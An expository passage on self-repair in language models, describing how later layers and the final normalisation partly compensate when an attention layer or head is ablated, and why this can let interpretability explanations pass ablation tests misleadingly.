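McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated for an ablated layer in two ways. When they ablated attention layer 18, the direct effect of attention layer 20 increased substantially, while the effects of most other attention layers hardly changed. Many later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so it had not learned to compensate by being trained with parts missing. On average, the compensation was only partial.

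*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports self-repair in several model families when single attention heads are removed. The repair was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts. Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms. One is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. If an ablation reduces that size by 10%, every remaining contribution to the logits grows by about 11%, even though no other layer has changed its output. The other involves small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed.

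In self-repair, a later layer may contribute little until an earlier one is removed, whereas the two identical dog neurons each do the same thing whether or not the other is present. An explanation could therefore leave out the earlier layer and still pass an ablation test, even though that layer supplies much of the answer in normal use. Ablating the earlier layer while holding later layers at their original outputs would show its direct contribution, but would miss anything it normally contributes through them.
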